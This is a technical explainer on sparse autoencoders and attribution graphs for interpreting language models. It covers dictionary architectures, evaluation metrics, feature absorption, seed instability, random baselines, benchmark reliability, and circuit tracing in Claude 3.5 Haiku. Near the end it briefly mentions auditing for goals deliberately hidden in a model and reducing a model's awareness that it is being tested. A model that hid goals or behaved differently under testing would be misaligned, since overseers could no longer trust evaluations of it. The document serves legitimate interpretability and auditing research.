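| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest values across a whole batch, averaging $k$ per token |
| JumpReLU | Gives each latent a learned threshold and sets values below it to zero |
| Matryoshka | Requires small parts of the dictionary to rebuild the activation by themselves |

In the example, TopK with $k = 2$ would keep the two largest activations, 2.8 and 1.9, and drop latent 2, raising the squared error from 0.01 to 1.11. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that TopK gave lower reconstruction error than ReLU with the same number of active latents, and that its advantage grew with dictionary size. However, TopK allows as many latents for a comma as for a technical term, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal.

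BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. With $k = 64$ and a batch of 4,096 tokens, it keeps the 262,144 largest values in the batch, regardless of which tokens they belong to. After training there may be no batch to rank values across, so BatchTopK uses an estimated threshold instead, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. JumpReLU learns its thresholds during training. In the example, a threshold of 1.5 for every latent would remove latent 2 and leave the other two values at 2.8 and 1.9.

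Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, address a different problem. As a dictionary grows, one general latent may split into many narrow ones. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

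$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \|h - \hat{h}_{1 \ldots m}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{h}_{1 \ldots m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents, and $M$ might contain 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000. The first 2,000 latents have to give a reasonable reconstruction on their own, which favours general features, and the later ones can add detail.

### Measuring the fit

Researchers usually report two numbers for an SAE. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

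$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Allowing more active latents generally improves the reconstruction but makes the representation less sparse. Neither the reconstruction score nor L0, the number of active latents, shows whether the latents match the model's features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1 without explaining anything.

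The two measures can also mislead with ordinary dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%. With more realistic frequencies, where a few directions are common and most are rare, all the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

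This is a hard test because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference is typically about 0.45 for a signal of strength 1, compared with 0.16 in 768 dimensions. Still, TopK's success in the first setting shows that the directions were recoverable. The other SAEs missed them, but their explained variance did not show this.

A more practical check is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse it predicts text. Many papers compare the increase in prediction error with the increase from setting the activations to zero. On that scale, where 100% means no increase, Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream ruins a model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to estimate how much training compute a model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructions,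 which was 10% of GPT-4's.

### Labelling latents automatically

Training gives each latent a number but no name. A person can read the texts that activate a few dozen latents, but not millions. The usual solution adapts a method that OpenAI researchers published for neurons in 2023:

1. Collect passages that activate the latent, with its value at each token.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.
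3. Give the description and new passages to a language model, which predicts the latent's value at each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between predicted and actual values.

Bricken and colleagues used Claude for both the descriptions and the predictions, and collected 540 predictions for each latent. They drew examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning when only its strongest examples are shown. Claude predicted the values of latents much better than those of neurons.

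A description can get a high score even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description saying that it activates on every "stop" scores well, because random test passages rarely contain "stop" in other phrases. Testing on phrases such as "bus stop" would expose the error. Cases where a latent fails to activate on texts that fit its description are harder to measure, because someone has to find or write such texts without bias.

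A latent can also be labelled by its effect on the output. The simplest method multiplies the latent's direction by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that activates on a passage about cooking starch and whose list includes "food", "consumer" and "products". Labels based on outputs can differ from labels based on inputs, because the text that activates a latent may differ from the text it makes the model write. The survey cites evidence that labels based on outputs are more useful for controlling a model.

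### From one layer to GPT-4

Researchers went from applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to tiny models to applying them to commercial ones in less than a year. A dead latent is one that never activates on a large sample of text.

| Language model | Activations used | Latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer (2023) | MLP layer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | 4% of the dictionary with 4,096 latents |
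| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | 2%, 35% and 65% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through | Up to 16 million | 7% of the largest dictionary |

Bricken and colleagues made the most detailed case that single latents can be interpreted. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that raised its value above 5. No single neuron responded in a similar way, and the most closely correlated one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the prompt was the numbers from 1 to 10, setting the latent to its maximum made the model continue in Arabic script. A second model trained from a different random seed had a matching latent, with a correlation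 of 0.91 between the two.

They had chosen this latent because Arabic script is easy to identify. For a fairer comparison, one of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an independent study from the same period, also reported interpretable latents, in models with several layers.

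*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same typo in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and other programming errors.

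Templeton and colleagues tested what these latents do by fixing them at chosen values. When they set the bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic publicly demonstrated a similar change with *Golden Gate Claude*. When they set the code-error latent to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in correct code. At a large negative value, the model responded to code with a real bug by giving the output that the corrected code would have produced.

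These effects match the labels, which came from reading inputs and not from steering, so the labels are very unlikely to be arbitrary. But values several times the maximum don't occur in normal use, so the experiments show only that a direction can push the model towards a topic or an error message, not that the model relies on it when reading ordinary text. The evidence is better for a latent that tracks addition functions in code. Forcing it on made the model treat a multiplication function as addition and answer 3 instead of 2. It was also among the ten latents with the largest estimated influence when the model ran code that did contain addition.

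The GPT-4 study focused on training and evaluating sparse autoencoders. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents stopped activating, or became "dead". Gao and colleagues reduced this by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. In GPT-2 small, removing one latent changed the logits of an effective 10% to 14% of tokens, compared with about 60% for removing one coordinate of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that many latents, especially in GPT-4, didn't yet have a single meaning that fit their activations on random text.

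Few outside researchers could repeat this work on closed models, so public SAEs have been important. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, with JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It uses Matryoshka training and includes transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. It is still unclear whether the latents are real features, and partly random SAEs do almost as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests.

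### Latents for known and unknown entities

Some latents seem to represent whether the model knows about an entity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes latents that activate when a model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's, and others that activate when it doesn't. Steering with these latents made a chat model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent facts about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

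The SAEs were trained on the base model, before it learned to refuse anything, yet their directions affected the chat model's refusals. This suggests that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism for recognising names. The directions also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the final token, which partly explains how they work. But a model could recognise a footballer's name and still make up the player's birthplace, so these latents can explain only some hallucinations.

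### Days of the week in a circle

An SAE's dictionary consists of single directions, but some concepts may need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a feature irreducible if it can't be split into two independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude can be treated as separate features, and so can dog breeds, since a dog described as one breed isn't described as another. A circle can't be split in either way. Its points have coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

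An SAE tends to cover a circle with many latents because this lowers the L1 penalty. With two latents along perpendicular axes, a point at 45° on a unit circle needs activations of 0.71 and 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. A latent that points straight at it needs an activation of only 1. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the shapes they formed. In GPT-2 small they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. In Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the claim that the models use such circles to add days or months to a date.

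Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle is continuous, because mentioning an early hour moved the activation towards the previous day and a late hour moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this again in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations of the seven days and moved the layer 2 activation around it at constant speed. The model's output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. When they did the same near the end of the network, the output changed more smoothly, which may explain why earlier work had found a continuous response.

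The hour shifted the activation along the ring of days by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. On prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Moving it along a direction outside the ring that separated late hours from early ones changed the prediction by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations also formed seven clusters with largely empty space between them.

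The evidence therefore still supports the circular order of the days, but the points between them don't seem to have any meaning in the model. A dictionary with one latent per day loses less information than it would if the ring were continuous, but it still omits the order of the days, which researchers can recover only by comparing the latents' directions.

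## Tests of whether sparse features are real and useful

An SAE always returns a dictionary of latents, whether or not they match anything the model uses. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list every feature in a model, so that people could check it for features involved in lying, for example. For that to work, a latent has to activate whenever its feature is present, and it should reappear when the SAE is retrained. Standard evaluation scores should also be much lower for an SAE that has learned little. Since 2024, researchers have found problems with all three. They have also found that simpler methods usually work better for finding a concept chosen in advance.

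### A latent for S that misses "short"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs on a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. It compared the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with linear probes trained for the 26 letters. One latent in layer 3 activated on most tokens that start with S, so from its examples it looked like a "starts with S" feature. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. A latent that responds to variants of the word "short" activated instead.

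The researchers then ablated the "short" latent while the model was naming the word's first letter. The logit for S fell sharply relative to the other letters. After they removed the probe's S direction from the latent, ablating it had no significant effect. The "short" latent was therefore supplying information about the first letter as well as the word. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly as that latent.

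Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it follows from how SAEs are trained. If the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $t$, the activation for "short" is $s + t$. Two latents, one along each direction, rebuild it with values of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent along $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds it equally well with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. The SAE still needs an S latent for other words, but its loss is lower if that latent stays off for "short".

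Absorption happens whenever one feature appears only together with a more general one. In an artificial dataset with four features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the other two.

Absorption is more harmful than ordinary splitting. One Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L", which a researcher who wants the letter can combine. Absorption leaves scattered exceptions that don't show up among a latent's strongest examples. For example, a latent for deception could miss one kind of deception because that kind has its own latent.

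Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the linear probes at identifying first letters. The measured rates are probably too low, because they count only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent activates in its place. Newer designs such as *Tree SAE* (2026) are meant to learn the feature hierarchy explicitly, and are tested for absorption and splitting with the same first-letter tasks.

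### Latents that miss similar texts

First letters might be an unusually hard case. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a test that doesn't require choosing a property in advance. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

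Most of the latents tested in a million-latent Gemma Scope SAE scored well. But of the 1,347 whose automatic labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples. Poor imitation therefore explains few of the failures.

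Only 6% of the well-labelled latents had this problem, but Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. The rest were too rare in the sample or often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, so the 6% applies to the latents that were easiest to test. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider, across seven types of SAE.

Huang and colleagues used paraphrases to study a similar problem in TopK SAEs for GPT-2, looking at latents that were active between 0.5% and 5% of the time. When the number of active latents per token, $k$, rose from 32 to 128, the chance that such a latent stayed active on a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Making the dictionary four times as wide had almost no effect. But the widest dictionary had only 12,288 latents, so width could still matter in SAEs as large as the ones Tian and colleagues tested.

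The likely cause is the TopK cutoff. Rare latents often barely pass it, so a small change in wording can push another latent above them. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94% turned off on the paraphrase, compared with under 1% of those furthest above it. Some of these changes may be correct, because a latent that responds to a particular word should turn off when the paraphrase removes that word.

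Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction error would have made the rare latents less reliable. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors on paraphrases. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by about 9 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction.

### Different seeds, different latents

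Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

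Two SAEs trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

Latents with a counterpart had better labels on average, but some latents without one were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run would find.

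The overlap depends heavily on the settings. It fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. So it isn't surprising that Bricken and colleagues, who also used an L1 penalty on a tiny model, found their Arabic latent again in a second model. But we can't infer from their result what to expect of a large TopK dictionary.

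Some of the instability may be less serious than it looks from these percentages. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a training run with a different seed. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for predicting text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, but they reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred across seeds.

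A plane is the simplest example of this. Three latents whose directions are 120° apart can rebuild any point in the plane. A second SAE could do equally well with these directions rotated by 60°. Each latent would then have a similarity of 0.5 with its nearest counterparts, so Paulo and Belrose would count none of them as shared, even though both SAEs represent the same plane. Comparing whole subspaces would reveal the agreement, but it wouldn't justify giving each latent its own meaning, because the SAE could have divided the plane in many other ways.

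### No canonical dictionary

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes what the latents represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features cannot be broken down further.

One test of completeness adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error contributes something the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raises it mostly duplicates what was already there. Small SAEs leave some features out altogether. In GPT-2 small, an SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close match in an SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77, compared with 0.48 when it was inactive.

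A different problem with large dictionaries is that their latents can represent combinations of features instead of individual features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours the nine combinations, although a "blue square" latent adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

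To find out whether real latents are combinations like this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check these breakdowns, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

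The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so this list may not fully describe the Einstein latent. Still, the experiment shows that many latents in a large dictionary are partly combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They tested only two language models and none of the very large dictionaries, but their results give no reason to think that more latents would solve the problem.

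### Good labels for random networks

An unstable dictionary could still describe the model usefully, and researchers have often cited high interpretability scores as evidence that a dictionary does so. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automatic labelling scores did not distinguish these SAEs from those for trained models.

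A transformer with random weights still gives every token its own embedding, and traces of that embedding survive in later layers. An SAE can therefore find latents that respond to particular words or groups of words, and a language model can label them. A good label shows that a latent responds to a recognisable pattern in the text, but not that the model being studied learned this pattern or uses it.

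### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues asked a similar question about the SAE itself. On their synthetic data with realistic frequencies, described in the previous section, three of four architectures missed nearly all the true directions despite explaining most of the variance. Similarly, on a second synthetic dataset with correlated features, the same three explained 77% to 84% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true direction and its closest latent was only 0.31 to 0.44, compared with 0.64 for TopK, the fourth architecture.

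For real activations, whose true directions are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues trained handicapped SAEs as a baseline:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** Random vectors determine what activates each latent. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

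The third version is based on an observation from ordinary training. After 5% of its training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their initial values.

Besides reconstruction, they used three standard tests. The labelling test measures how accurately a language model, given a latent's description, can predict which texts activate that latent. The probing test uses the single best latent to classify texts by properties such as language or sentiment. The editing test swaps latent values between two inputs, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

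In the headline results, the baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs on labelling (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), though these figures don't all come from the same baseline. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
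| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The editing scores also overstate how well the edits worked. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 because it would preserve all the other facts, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to no effect. In layer 19, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test couldn't distinguish good SAEs from bad ones there.

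The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline overall, but it is also the least random. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given feature $f$. A latent required to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to $r$ can therefore point along $0.8r + 0.6f$, which has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. The encoder is also free to learn. This objection has limited force, because raising the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31 to the feature, yet the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

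Fully trained SAEs did better than the baselines overall. Across 30 comparisons on three sets of activations, they were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing, so it is too strong to say that the baselines matched them. But an SAE with largely random directions can come within a few points of a trained one on the tests the field relies on, so a high score by itself is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs, and recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design.

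### Auditing SAEBench

The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its tests in three ways. He repeated them on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores of other SAEs during training, and compared the scores with the right answers on synthetic data. Two tests did badly:

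- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the latents most associated with gender.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** ablates the latents most associated with one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes.

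SCR and TPP scores both fell as the SAEs trained when 500 latents were ablated. On synthetic data, TPP scores with the standard 10 latents were essentially uncorrelated with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using either test.

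The best test was a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Repeating it on one SAE changed the score very little, so a difference of 0.008 between two single runs was reliable when the probe used five latents. For the older version with a single latent, a difference had to be at least 0.035 to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in Korznikov and colleagues' headline comparison. They averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but part of the apparent tie may still come from a noisy test.

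Probing scores were generally higher for SAEs that better recovered the true features in the synthetic data, but the scores levelled off too early. With 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs. The tests were also unreliable for the comparisons that researchers make most often. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants: four measures of reconstruction, the newer probing test with one or five latents, and the main editing score. A small improvement reported from one training run may therefore be due to chance.

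The audit's synthetic data contains no language, so Chanin couldn't check the labelling and editing tests against correct answers. The experiments on training used only one language model.

### Probing and steering for known concepts

An imperfect SAE dictionary could still be the best tool for a practical task. Researchers had good reason to hope that classifiers built on SAE latents would be more robust than ordinary probes, because a classifier limited to a few interpretable latents should be less able to learn irrelevant cues.

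In 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAE probes with plain logistic regression on the original activations, including in conditions that should have favoured SAEs: few training examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse in all of these conditions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar negative results from a safety-related probing task in March 2025. The team had predicted that sparse probes would generalise better to new kinds of data, but concludes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this prediction was largely false. Attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from a model had also gone poorly, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

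Steering experiments have had the same outcome. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that steering with SAE latents worked less well than prompting the model or adding a difference-in-means vector. More recently, according to Google DeepMind, a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts was the best method when Anthropic wanted to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested.

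The problems with individual latents help explain these results. Anyone with labelled examples of a concept can compute a direction for exactly that concept. SAE training doesn't target a concept chosen in advance, so the nearest latent may be too narrow, mixed with something else, or missing some cases because of absorption. A researcher also has to choose the latent, often by a label based only on what activates it. The comparison is fair if the goal is to detect or control a known concept, and for that purpose SAEs take more compute to train and are usually less effective.

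### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues responded in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Google DeepMind similarly regards SAEs as a powerful tool for finding things nobody was looking for, but recommends building a dataset once researchers have a clear target.

The argument is good because a probe can only find a property that somebody has already thought to label, while an SAE can suggest properties to look for. The latents for known and unknown entities are an example, and SAEs have also helped researchers find a goal that others had deliberately hidden in a model. SAEs can do this despite many of the flaws described above. A latent that misses "short" is a poor detector of words beginning with S, but it is enough to suggest that the model represents first letters. A researcher can then collect examples, train a probe and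 use patching to test whether the model relies on the property.

That last step is essential, because even a random network can produce latents with convincing labels. The entity latents are credible mainly because steering with them changed whether the model refused to answer. The argument applies only to latents that an SAE does find. Failing to find a deception latent in a dictionary is weak evidence about the model, since another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced one.

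The evidence that SAEs are good at discovery is also thinner than the evidence against them in other uses. It consists mostly of success stories, which don't show how many false leads the researchers followed or whether another method would have found the same thing with less effort. SAEBench doesn't measure discovery either, because its tests start from known concepts or from latents picked at random. Experiments in which one group hides a goal in a model and another has to find it are more informative, because the first group knows the right answer.

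## Attribution graphs: tracing the computation behind one answer

An SAE can show which latents are active on a prompt, but not how some of them lead to others or to the answer. Researchers use attribution graphs to trace those connections for one output at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

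### Transcoders

It is hard to trace how one latent affects another through an MLP. The effect passes through thousands of neurons with nonlinear activation functions, so it depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP layer. Like an SAE, it has an encoder, a sparse code $z$ and a decoder, but it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the input. Papers on attribution graphs call the entries of $z$ "features", although, like an SAE's latents, they may not match anything the model represents.

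Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is therefore

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

where $z_k$ contains the activations of the features that read layer $k$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ contains what they write to layer $\ell$.

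One cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the model actually strengthens the signal step by step, the CLT hides that process.

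The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

### From a prompt to a graph

The method has seven steps:

1. Train a CLT and swap it in for all the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. At each layer and position, add an error term to the replacement model, equal to the MLP's real output minus the CLT's prediction.
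3. Freeze the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from the original run.
4. Compute how much each active feature contributes to every later one and to the output.
5. Prune the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features that play the same role on this prompt.
7. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

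Without the error terms, the replacement model only approximates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. With the error terms and frozen values, it reproduces every activation and logit exactly, but only on the chosen prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

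Freezing makes step 4 simple. The only nonlinear operations left are the activation functions of the features themselves. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads. These routes run along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The contributions to a feature sum to its total input, before its activation function.

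To find each feature's influence on the output over longer paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the contributions and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its connections. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled values, the influence over all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the logit for "Austin" gets 0.2 of its input directly from Texas features and 0.5 from features that promote saying "Austin" (these numbers are invented). If the "Austin" features get 0.6 of their input from the Texas features, the total influence of the Texas features on the logit is $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$.

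The default pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group them by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Writing the acronym requires only the word's first letter, so the three features form one group. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough.

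To check the graph in step 7, researchers usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. The procedure holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so checks on features before that layer can't fail, because any effect there automatically agrees with the graph. Changes in the model's output are better evidence that the graph is right.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

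Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that the state is Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of both.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed into "say Austin", which raises the logit of the answer. The graph also contains shortcuts, including a direct positive connection from the Dallas features to "Austin".

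The researchers fixed their labels and groups before running the interventions. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

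They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and collected the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing of the tests because simply damaging the model would be unlikely to produce that particular wrong answer. Quirke attempted similar transfers with attention heads, but here the transfer worked. Some swaps with places other than US states needed a stronger intervention.

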